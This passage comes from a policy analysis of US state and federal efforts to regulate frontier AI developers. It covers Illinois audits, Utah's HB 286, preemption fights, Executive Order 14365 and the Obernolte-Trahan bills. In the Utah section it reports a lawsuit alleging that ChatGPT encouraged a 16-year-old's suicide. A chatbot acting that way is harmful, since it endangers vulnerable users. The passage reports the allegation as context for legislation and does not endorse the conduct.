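TechNet's main complaint was that Illinois would make private auditors decide whether companies were complying before anyone had agreed on how to audit AI safety. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told the committee that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices." Such standards exist for financial audits and cover things like collecting evidence and documenting conclusions, but not how to judge whether a company adequately tested a model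 for deception.

The audit's limited scope answers much of this objection. An auditor does not need a national standard to find out whether a company ran a test it promised. Vague frameworks are harder to audit. If a company promises "appropriate" testing, two competent auditors could disagree about whether it kept its word. The act also leaves auditors to decide which deviations are "material" and what counts as substantial compliance. These uncertainties are a good reason to develop standards before the first audits, and they give companies a reason to make specific promises. They are a weaker reason to have no audits, because the attorney general must already decide whether companies follow vague frameworks, with less information than an auditor would have.

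Another concern is that companies choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if its fee does not depend on the findings. Financial auditing has the same problem. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. SB 315 creates no equivalent board. It also does not define "financial interest," so it is unclear whether a firm that sells consulting services to a developer could also audit it.

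SB 315 does provide some protection. The auditor must disclose conflicts of interest and explain its methods, and the lead auditor must sign the results. Because the developer must publish the report, outsiders can compare auditors and notice one that never finds anything wrong, although redactions will make this harder. The state would address the incentive more directly if it assigned auditors itself or paid them from fees it collects from developers. Illinois already plans to charge large developers for the cost of administering the act, so a later amendment could add auditors' fees to that charge.

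There may also be too few qualified auditors. Latham & Watkins warns that accounting and compliance firms may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or enough independence from the companies. The researchers who know the most about frontier models often work for the developers or have financial ties to them. If only two or three firms qualify, they will face little competition.

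Supporters can point to the 2028 start date, which MultiState estimated would give the field about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. There should also be few audits at first, because few companies qualify as large frontier developers. The competence rule refers to experience either employing or contracting with technical experts, so an established auditing firm could bring in specialists if it had some experience doing so. Latham & Watkins suggests that firms already auditing cybersecurity might be able to develop the remaining expertise in time.

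## Republican state legislators and the cross-party defense of state authority

Democrats wrote every frontier-model law that states have enacted. Republicans have introduced similar bills in Utah and Michigan, but none has passed, and many other Republican legislators oppose federal efforts to stop states from regulating AI. This puts them at odds with the Trump administration, which wants states to leave regulation to Congress. The sharpest clash came in February 2026, when the White House called Utah's HB 286, a bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, "unfixable."

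### The conservative case

Conservatives who defend state AI laws usually argue first from federalism, the division of power between the national and state governments. On March 3, 2026, more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked President Trump to ease the pressure on Utah and other states considering AI bills, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They called state action "fully consistent with conservative principles," as quoted in Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026).

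Justin Haskins of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, defended state authority on constitutional grounds in the Washington Examiner article *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026). The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states, or to the people, the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government, and states have long used their powers to protect consumers and children. This is a good reason for states to act while Congress does nothing, but Congress can still override them where the Constitution gives it power to act.

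Other Republicans think Congress is too slow. Tracy Pennycuick, a Pennsylvania state senator who sponsored a chatbot safety bill, said in NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) that she was only "mildly interested" in what Washington was doing. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, liked the idea of a strong federal law but wanted states to keep their authority until one exists. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, called the ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025 "really, genuinely scary." Paxton and Skrmetti objected to a ban with nothing in its place, so a federal law with real protections might satisfy them.

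Child protection gives the case much of its emotional force. Fiefia has often told the story of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose family is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. In a floor speech covered in UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026), Fiefia said the company rushed out its chatbot to beat a competitor without following its own safety protocols. If he is right, a law requiring companies to keep their own safety promises would have addressed the problem directly.

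The same legislators tend to distrust large technology companies. Paxton said these companies had a poor record of regulating themselves. Utah's Republicans had already passed laws on social media and app stores over the industry's objections, and an opinion article in Deseret News (2026) urged them to put their voters ahead of a White House that was "siding with Big Tech." Haskins warned conservatives not to confuse limited government with "no rules for the biggest players." He also argued that without American rules, multinational companies would apply European and Chinese ones everywhere. That argument is weaker, because a company that follows Europe's rules worldwide would still have to follow them after Utah passed its own.

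### Fiefia's bill

Fiefia, whose parents came from Tonga, managed technology sales at Google and the software company Workday before he joined the Utah House in January 2025. In his first year he passed the Digital Choice Act, which requires social media companies to let users move their data to rival services. That June he wrote a letter to Utah's congressional delegation opposing the ten-year moratorium. KSL's *How Trump's 'big beautiful bill' could wreck Utah's groundbreaking AI laws* reports that 62 state legislators signed it. He told the station that the country could win the AI race "with a seat belt."

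Utah's HB 286, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), copied much of California's SB 53. Large frontier developers would have had to publish and follow a public safety plan covering the same ten subjects as the frontier AI framework required by SB 53. They would also have had to publish summaries of their risk assessments before releasing a new frontier model.

Fiefia's main addition was a child protection plan. A large frontier developer would have needed one if it ran a chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors. The plan had to explain how the company assessed and reduced the risk of its chatbot seriously harming a child. Serious harm meant behavior that, if a person did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing a minor's death, injury or severe emotional distress. As with catastrophic risk, the company would have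 chosen its own precautions and been required to follow them.

Large developers would have had 15 days to report safety incidents to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, or 24 hours if the danger was imminent, the same as California's deadline for such cases. But Utah's deadlines would have applied to more events. A developer would have had to report the theft or accidental release of a frontier model's weights even if nobody had been hurt, which none of the three enacted laws requires. It would also have had to report incidents in which its chatbot harmed a child.

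The whistleblower rules were also broader than California's. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks, while HB 286 would have protected any employee of a frontier developer, including one who reported a danger to a child. An employee who suffered retaliation could have sued for reinstatement, double back pay, other damages and legal fees. HB 286 was weaker than California's law in one respect, since it did not shift the burden of proof to the employer.

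The attorney general could have sought up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, the same limits as in New York. Smaller frontier developers would not have had to file the transparency and incident reports that California requires of them.

### The White House letter and the end of the bill

A Utah House committee approved HB 286 on January 27 by 8 votes to 0, with two members not voting (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). White House officials were soon pressing Fiefia to drop it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed the dispute on February 15, citing a source who said the officials had spoken with Fiefia several times in the previous two weeks but had offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable.

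On February 12, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate, to oppose the bill. The one-sentence message, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), states that the administration is "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable" bill that goes against its AI agenda, but gives no reasons. Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, said the White House had raised national security concerns without explaining them, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026).

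Supporters accused the White House of breaking its word, because Trump's December 2025 executive order had exempted child-safety laws from the federal preemption it called for. The exemption covered the bill's child protection plan but not its public safety plan, so the accusation is only partly fair. But the White House could have asked Fiefia to remove the public safety plan, and according to Axios' source, it asked only that he abandon the bill. A White House official later told NPR that the administration had never told a state it could not protect children.

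Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, a newsletter article supporting the bill, found another inconsistency. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had praised Governor Hochul for bringing New York's RAISE Act closer to SB 53, yet the administration opposed a Utah bill that followed the same model. Sacks could reasonably answer that he wanted existing state laws to match and no new ones to pass.

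The action history in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments*, a bill-tracking page, shows that HB 286 never left the House. The House "circled" the bill (put it on hold) on February 5, sent it to the Rules Committee on March 3, and struck its enacting clause, the words that would make it law, on March 6, the last day of the session. BillTrack50, another tracker, also lists it as not passed. Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill died in the Senate, but this may be confusion with HB 438, Fiefia's separate chatbot bill, which passed the House 68 to 1 and failed in the Senate 12 to 15, according to PRIA. Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew HB 286. Fiefia may have agreed to give it up, but neither tracker lists a formal withdrawal.

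The House circled HB 286 a week before the letter, which also complicates the common story that the letter killed the bill. UPR reported the reverse order, placing the letter a few days before House Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to circle the bill. Private pressure may already have begun when the House circled it. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, told Axios that the memo had "created enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it." White House opposition most likely turned the pause into a defeat, with help from Utah leaders who had their own doubts.

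### Republicans who sided with the White House

Cullimore had voiced his doubts in January, before the letter. In Deseret News' *Deadly AI relationships with children?* (2026), he said Utah had always kept a "super light touch" on AI development and regulated its effects instead. He worried that HB 286 would influence how companies built future models and might conflict with Trump's order. House Speaker Mike Schultz also sympathized with the administration. Cabrera's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* (2026) quotes him objecting to state law "telling the federal government around what to do on national security."

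Both men had signed Fiefia's 2025 letter against the moratorium, according to KSL and FOX 13. They wanted Utah to keep its authority over AI but did not want to use it on frontier developers. Even Governor Spencer Cox, whom the press often cited as a critic of the White House, made a similar distinction. He told a Washington audience that developing a model to compete with China was "one thing," but that it was his business if companies sold sexualized chatbots to children in Utah.

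Some Republicans elsewhere also preferred narrower laws or none. Florida's House speaker, Daniel Perez, refused to take up an AI bill backed by Governor Ron DeSantis and said he shared the White House's view of state laws. Giovanni Capriglione, who wrote Texas's 2025 AI law, told Bloomberg Government that states should ban specific unwanted uses instead of legislating on what AI "could theoretically do" (*AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns*, 2026).

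Cullimore had a point, because HB 286 would have required companies to review their safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. But the bill set no design or safety threshold, so it would have had little influence on development. Schultz's complaint has less support in the text, because the bill imposed no duties on the federal government, excluded risks from lawful federal activity and let companies redact documents to protect national security.

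Schultz had a stronger case if he meant that biological weapons and cyberattacks are national concerns. Fiefia said in December 2026 that the federal government should address catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states should keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. Taken literally, that would leave half of HB 286 to the federal government. Yet he plans to bring the bill back in 2027, when he will be a state senator, and is considering adding mandatory audits. The positions are compatible if states are to act only until Congress does. He told Bloomberg Government that he supported a federal standard but that "silencing states is not the answer."

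A January poll also suggests that Utah voters agree with Fiefia. More than 90 percent supported every part of HB 286, and 61 percent opposed Trump's order against state AI laws. However, the Secure AI Project and Encode, two of the groups that sponsored SB 53, paid for the poll.

### Michigan and Massachusetts

Representative Sarah Lightner of Michigan, also a Republican, introduced a stricter bill than Utah's, the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025), in June 2025, along with a bill creating new crimes for the misuse of AI. HB 4668 would require large developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities, adopt safeguards and hire outside auditors. Its spending thresholds for coverage are $100 million a year on foundation models and $5 million on an individual model, according to Gander Newsroom (2025). The bill defines a critical risk as one that could kill or seriously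 harm more than 100 people or cause more than $100 million in damage, a tenth of California's damage threshold.

The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, predicted that Lightner's bills would drive AI development out of the state, probably to Asia. Michigan has no leading frontier developer, though the prediction could discourage legislators who hope to attract one. Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) noted support from both parties. A House committee approved the bill that September, but the House referred it to committee again a week later, according to LegiPlex, a legislative tracker. In mid-2026, CSIS described the bill as not close to final approval.

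In Massachusetts, the frontier bill comes from Democrats. Senator Barry Finegold filed the original proposal, and a committee rewrote it as the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 2630* (2025), which Senator Michael Moore reported in October 2025. The new version would require disclosures from developers with more than $500 million in revenue and create a trust fund to give grants for AI development. As in California, developers would have to disclose how they use outside evaluators but would not have to hire any.

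A later text from the Massachusetts Legislature would go much further, requiring large developers to hire an outside evaluator at least every 120 days to assess each type of catastrophic risk and the company's safeguards against it. Illinois's audit, by contrast, covers only compliance. In *Amendment #166 to H5562*, Massachusetts Representative Mark Cusack separately proposed adding a frontier transparency act to another bill. Massachusetts had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026.

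### The June 2026 letter and shared bill text

On June 16, 2026, 203 legislators from 42 states wrote to Congress to oppose a three-year freeze on state AI laws proposed in a House discussion draft. They included 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*. The signers, including Fiefia, feared that technology companies would "weaponize such a provision in court" against state laws. They make up less than 3 percent of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators, and they did not have to agree on how states should use the authority they wanted to keep.

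Legislators also coordinate through standing groups. Fiefia and Monique Priestley, a Democratic representative from Vermont, lead a task force on state AI laws for Future Caucus, a nonprofit that brings younger legislators together. Fiefia has presented this cooperation as an answer to complaints about a patchwork of conflicting state laws.

Much of the coordination is copying. HB 286 took its definition of catastrophic risk and the subjects of its public safety plan from California's SB 53, and the Massachusetts drafts took even that act's name. Michigan's bill resembles the stricter version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025. Advocacy groups also carry ideas between states. Fiefia said AI experts and child safety groups gave extensive input on his bill, according to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*.

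Shared text makes it easier for a company to comply in several states, but states that copy one another run fewer experiments, which is in tension with Fiefia's description of states as "laboratories of democracy." The provisions that test something new, such as Utah's child protection plan or Michigan's audits, would also give companies different rules to follow.

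## The case for barring states from regulating AI development

President Trump and many of his allies want states to stop regulating how companies develop AI models, but Congress has so far refused to require it. The Senate struck a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill in July 2025, and Republican leaders dropped a similar ban from the annual defense bill that December. Trump then ordered federal agencies, by executive order, to act against state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House sent Congress an outline for a statute. By early December 2026, neither the order nor the outline had overridden any state's frontier-model law.

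### The argument and who makes it

A developer trains a model once and sells it in every state. It cannot practically train a separate version for California, so a California rule about training or testing also affects the model that Texans use, even though Texans had no vote on the rule. In his executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump objected that state laws sometimes "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders." On this view, only Congress should make such rules, because it represents every state. The argument is weaker against laws on how AI is used. For example, a Texas employer that hires only Texans can ignore Connecticut's requirement that employers tell job applicants about an AI system.

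Supporters also argue that large companies can afford to comply with many state laws more easily than small ones can. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called a 50-state patchwork "a startup killer" (quoted in Jacobs, 2025, *Trump's executive order seeks to centralize AI regulation at the federal level*). Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a similar point at a May 2026 event covered in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Andy Jung of TechFreedom, another think tank, warned at the same event that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep passing different laws.

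Trump emphasizes competition with China. In a November 2025 post quoted in StateScoop's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025), he wrote that without "one Federal Standard" China would "easily catch us." If a few months' delay could decide the race, a state legislature that weighs only its own residents' interests might cause the country to lose it.

The position's main advocates in Congress have been Senator Ted Cruz of Texas and Representative Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader. David Sacks defended it as Trump's White House AI adviser. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also supported a moratorium, according to S&P Global (2025). The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, is more selective and wants a federal framework to distinguish protections such as child safety and transparency from "Colorado-style ideological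 mandates," a reference to Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems.

The objection that one state would be governing the others is most persuasive against a law like SB 1047, which could have made a company withhold a dangerous model from everyone. The laws states have enacted since then mostly require companies to produce documents. When California makes a developer publish its safety framework, Texans lose little and can also read the framework. The argument that regulation hurts start-ups is also weak against these laws, because they largely exempt small companies.

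When Trump signed the order, he said the United States was "winning by a lot" against China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). States had enacted more than a hundred AI laws that year. Supporters of barring state regulation can answer that many of those laws had not yet taken effect, and that a lead is easier to keep than to recover. But none of the enacted frontier laws requires a state to approve a model before release, so any delay would have to come from paperwork, audits or a company's own safeguards.

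All three arguments support a single national rule. They support banning state laws without a federal replacement only if the country is better off with no rules than with rules that vary by state. Many Republicans who resisted the moratorium rejected that assumption.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's package of tax and spending changes. They were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority but restricts provisions that have little to do with the federal budget. Those restrictions could have blocked a plain ban on enforcing state laws, so Cruz tied it to federal money. States that took a share of $500 million in new broadband funding would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws.

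The new money was for the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.45 billion fund created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet access. A state could in theory have refused the new money and kept its laws. Opponents feared the wording would also endanger BEAD money that states already expected, which would have made refusal very expensive.

Many Republicans also opposed the moratorium. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025), House Democrats later counted 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and 260 state legislators against it. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who had voted for the House bill, said she had not known it contained the moratorium, which she called "a violation of state rights."

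Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried most that the moratorium would block state laws protecting children online. She and Cruz briefly agreed on a five-year version with exemptions for some of those laws, but she decided the exemptions were too weak and withdrew her support. She then led the effort to remove the moratorium, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do on July 1.

Fewer senators opposed preemption in principle than the vote suggests. After the compromise collapsed, supporters had little to gain by voting for a provision that was about to lose, and some were pushing for preemption again within months. But the moratorium failed for two reasons that would recur: it offered nothing to replace the state laws it would have suspended, and it threatened child-safety laws that Republican states had passed.

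### The defense bill

The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, also proposed denying some broadband money to states with burdensome AI laws. In November, Scalise said House leaders were looking for a way to put a ban into the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes that defense bill every year, so members often attach unrelated measures to it. Trump endorsed the idea the next day and said Congress could also pass a separate bill.

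Unlike the budget package, the defense bill would need 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Democrats. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called the ban "a poison pill" and promised that Democrats would block it. Republicans were divided again. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida called the ban "a subsidy to Big Tech" that would stop states from protecting children and from controlling data centers' use of power and water.

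A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general also wrote to Congress to oppose a ban, stressing the risks to children, according to Weaver and Cease in *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers*. The House Democrats objected to the procedure too, arguing that leaders were trying to slip a policy the Senate had already rejected into a must-pass bill without the usual committee hearings.

House leaders were still working on a proposal to block state AI laws on November 20, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025). *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reported that some Republicans wanted to spare state laws on child safety and fraud. By early December, the leaders had given up on including the ban in the defense bill. A narrower ban might have won back a few Republicans, but it would not have satisfied Democrats who objected to suspending state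 safeguards before a federal law existed.

### What Executive Order 14365 directs

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws in court, withhold money and develop federal rules that might override them. Critics dispute whether the agencies have the legal power to do all of this.

Three of the tasks were due on March 11, 2026, and the agencies missed all three deadlines, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026).

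| Who must act | Task | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Create a task force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9 |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11 | Still unpublished in late April |
| Commerce Department | Set terms denying some BEAD money to states on the list | March 11 | No terms by September 30 |
| Federal Trade Commission | Explain when federal law overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful output | March 11 | Proposal opened for comment July 1 |
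| Federal Communications Commission | Begin considering a national disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after Commerce identifies the laws | Depends on the list |
| All agencies | Consider attaching similar terms to other grants | None | No sign of withheld money by June |
| White House advisers | Recommend a federal statute | None | Framework published March 20 |

The biggest threats to frontier laws like SB 53 are the Commerce Department's list of state laws and a possible federal disclosure standard. The department must identify laws that force developers to disclose information in ways that would violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution, and it could try to include California's required frameworks and transparency reports. The Federal Communications Commission could then consider a federal disclosure standard to replace them. The commission's deadline depends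 on the Commerce Department's list, which is late, so work on the standard has been delayed too.

The order says that the White House's proposed statute must not override otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, the state's own purchase and use of AI, or data centers and computing infrastructure, except for general permitting reforms. These exemptions apply only to the proposed statute, so the order does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law or the Commerce Department from calling one onerous. AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reports that the White House has said it would not target state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, but officials could change that policy.

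Governor DeSantis and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, criticized the order, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025). Six days after Trump signed it, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill to bar federal spending to carry it out. In CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, he called the order an "illegal power grab" and predicted that courts would strike it down. Sacks answered critics by describing it as a tool against only "the most onerous and excessive state regulation."

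### What the order has achieved

The Justice Department's most visible action was against Colorado, whose law is the only one the order names. Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado on April 9, 2026, and the department moved to join the case on April 24. The move appeared to be the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). AP's report in June that there was no indication the administration had gone to court against a state's AI law was therefore incomplete.

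The Colorado law required companies to prevent AI from discriminating in areas such as lending, hiring and student admissions. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies guard against unintended differences between groups while permitting discrimination meant to increase diversity. This argument does not depend on whether AI crosses state lines, and it would be hard to apply to SB 53, which has no comparable rule on discrimination.

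No court ruled on xAI's lawsuit. On May 14, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker law that mainly requires companies to notify people when AI influences important decisions about them. The lawsuit may have added pressure, but Polis, a Democrat, had already wanted to soften the original law, and legislators were trying to amend or delay it before xAI sued. The administration got much of what it wanted in Colorado without showing that a court would strike down the original law.

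In November, the Justice Department announced that it would fold the AI task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, using the administration's preferred name for AI. The January memorandum that created the original task force made challenging state laws its "sole responsibility." The new task force coordinates all the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*. Its announced priorities include threats to critical infrastructure and national security, though it could still sue states.

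The funding threat remains unresolved. About $21 billion of BEAD's budget is left now that states have planned their broadband networks. The order targets "non-deployment" money, which states may spend on things like job training and telehealth instead of building networks. In September, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency let states use some of the leftover money for another round of construction, but put off guidance on other uses. That guidance must also specify which states lose money over their AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026).

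States without AI laws are also waiting for their BEAD non-deployment funds. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that six senators, including the Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, asked for the guidance in September. New Hampshire alone has nearly $200 million at stake. Without the guidance, a state considering an AI bill cannot tell whether passing it would cost the state any funding, which might discourage cautious legislators even if the Commerce Department never penalizes anyone.

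Many state legislators have continued to propose AI bills despite Trump's threat. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told AP that states had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in the previous year, including some by Republicans. When asked about the threat, Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored Illinois's audit law, said her state was "pretty independent."

Some evidence suggests that federal pressure worked elsewhere. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports that 29 states had enacted AI laws in the first half of the year and suggests that preemption efforts may have reduced the number. Jacobs cites a count of 38 states for 2025, but that count covers nearly the whole year, so the comparison may exaggerate the drop.

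White House opposition helped stop AI bills in Florida and Utah without a lawsuit or a funding cut, because Republican leaders there deferred to the president. Such pressure has little effect on the Democratic legislatures that have passed the frontier AI laws.

### The legislative framework of March 2026

The White House published its recommendation to Congress on March 20, 2026. The four-page framework lists priorities and contains no statutory text. In it, the White House calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override conflicting state laws. The framework also covers child safety, privacy, the use of copyrighted work to train AI, and liability protection for companies, according to Proskauer (2026). The White House wanted Congress to pass a law based on the framework by the end of the year.

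The framework improved on the moratorium by offering Congress a replacement for the state laws. But it left Congress to settle the hardest questions, such as what duties a frontier developer should have and which state laws conflict with the national standard. Axios reported that Republicans would struggle to fit everything the White House wanted into one bill that could also win Democratic votes.

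Blackburn released her own 291-page draft at about the same time, so she had evidently objected to the moratorium but not to federal AI legislation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which opposes broad preemption, called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems," as quoted by Broadband Breakfast. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, acknowledged in May that Congress is "where preemption authority ultimately lies."

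Congress is set to miss the White House's deadline, and Democrats will control both chambers from January. Lau and colleagues report that the same elections gave Democrats 30 governorships and full control of six more state governments, so more states may pass AI laws before Congress acts. At a Washington panel on December 1, a technology lobbyist expected some federal movement on AI in the next year. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican, was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive law in that time, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center did not expect one, Keith reported.

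### The voluntary accord of September 2026

Without a statute, the administration has relied on voluntary arrangements with developers and made some use of existing powers. In June 2026, Trump signed an order asking companies to submit advanced models for voluntary federal review. The administration also imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to one of its models. In *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) called these measures an unprecedented expansion of federal oversight of frontier AI. The administration therefore objects more to state control of AI development than to government involvement as such.

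On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it has no legal force.

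The accord has some advantages over state law. It applies to its signers nationwide, took effect without a fight in Congress, and includes outside auditors, which California and New York dropped from their bills. But a company that breaks its promise faces only embarrassment or the president's displeasure, and the accord doesn't bind developers that didn't sign it. Wiener and Bores saw the same weakness in earlier voluntary commitments. Illinois, by contrast, will be able to seek penalties from a large developer that skips its audit.

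An agreement between the president and six companies also cannot override a state law, and New York continued preparing to enforce the RAISE Act after the signing.

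## The case for one federal standard: AI companies and the Obernolte-Trahan bills

Some critics of state AI laws accept that the largest developers should have binding safety duties, but want Congress to set them for the whole country. OpenAI, Anthropic, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who wrote the leading House bill, take this position. They differ from supporters of the 2025 moratorium, which would have suspended state laws without replacing them. Both groups favor some preemption, so the main questions about any federal bill are how strong its rules are and whether states may go further.

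### What the companies have asked for

OpenAI's position has changed the most since 2024, when it opposed SB 1047 and argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier AI. In comments on the White House's AI plan in March 2025, it offered to cooperate voluntarily with federal agencies in return for relief from state laws. That August it suggested that California treat a developer as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI. In December its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, welcomed New York's move toward California's text but said he still preferred a federal law. By May 2026 the company supported Illinois's SB 315, which included an audit requirement.

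OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism" because matching state laws come first and lead to a national standard. The approach works for the company only while states pass similar laws. New York's new office can already add disclosure duties that California lacks, and any state could pass a law closer to SB 1047.

OpenAI also conceded less than its switch from opposing SB 1047 to supporting SB 315 might suggest. Under SB 1047, a court could have found its precautions unreasonable, while SB 315 lets a developer choose its own precautions and delays the first audits until 2028. Illinois will also accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, which is similar to what OpenAI had asked California to do.

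Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but said that frontier safety would be better addressed at the federal level. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ten-year moratorium in a *New York Times* essay in June 2025 and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. A draft bill Anthropic circulated in October 2026 would override SB 53. A company can consistently support a state law and later ask Congress to replace it, provided the replacement protects the public at least as well.

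Google and Meta have committed less clearly to binding duties. In its comments on the White House plan, Google asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. Meta opposed SB 1047, and neither company took a listed position on SB 53. In September 2026, both signed the voluntary White House accord, which includes outside audits.

Both companies belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose president, Matt Schruers, has been a leading advocate of a single standard. When the White House published its framework in March, he praised its urgency but warned that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge." CCIA's economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from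 faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on CCIA's assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is little evidence of what preempting frontier laws, which bind a handful of companies, would save.

### The June 2026 draft

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026, joined by two other Republicans and two other Democrats. The 269-page text covered frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity and research. Its frontier provisions resembled the state laws, with disclosure duties, whistleblower protections and a form of third-party audit, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft set the revenue threshold for large developers at $500 million a year, as the three states do.

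In exchange, the draft would have stopped states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). States could still have applied general laws and regulated what happens once a company deploys a model. The freeze was therefore much narrower than the 2025 moratorium, and it came with federal duties.

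The freeze would still have affected laws unrelated to catastrophic risk. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's office named California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and parts of SB 942, on identifying AI-generated content. The duties in the draft did not directly replace these laws, so the case for replacing state rules with federal ones did not apply to them.

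Two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. The AFL-CIO labor federation and the advocacy groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge criticized its preemption clause. Within hours of the draft's release, the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission opposed it, saying it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue." One of those leaders, Ted Lieu of California, had led an earlier AI task force with Obernolte.

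### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills for the committees responsible for each subject. The frontier provisions became the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), which they introduced on July 23. The bill replaced the $500 million test with tiers based on both revenue and spending on AI development. Both figures are totals for a company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

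| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Frontier AI framework, yearly compliance audit, registration |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Ongoing assessment by an independent verification organization |

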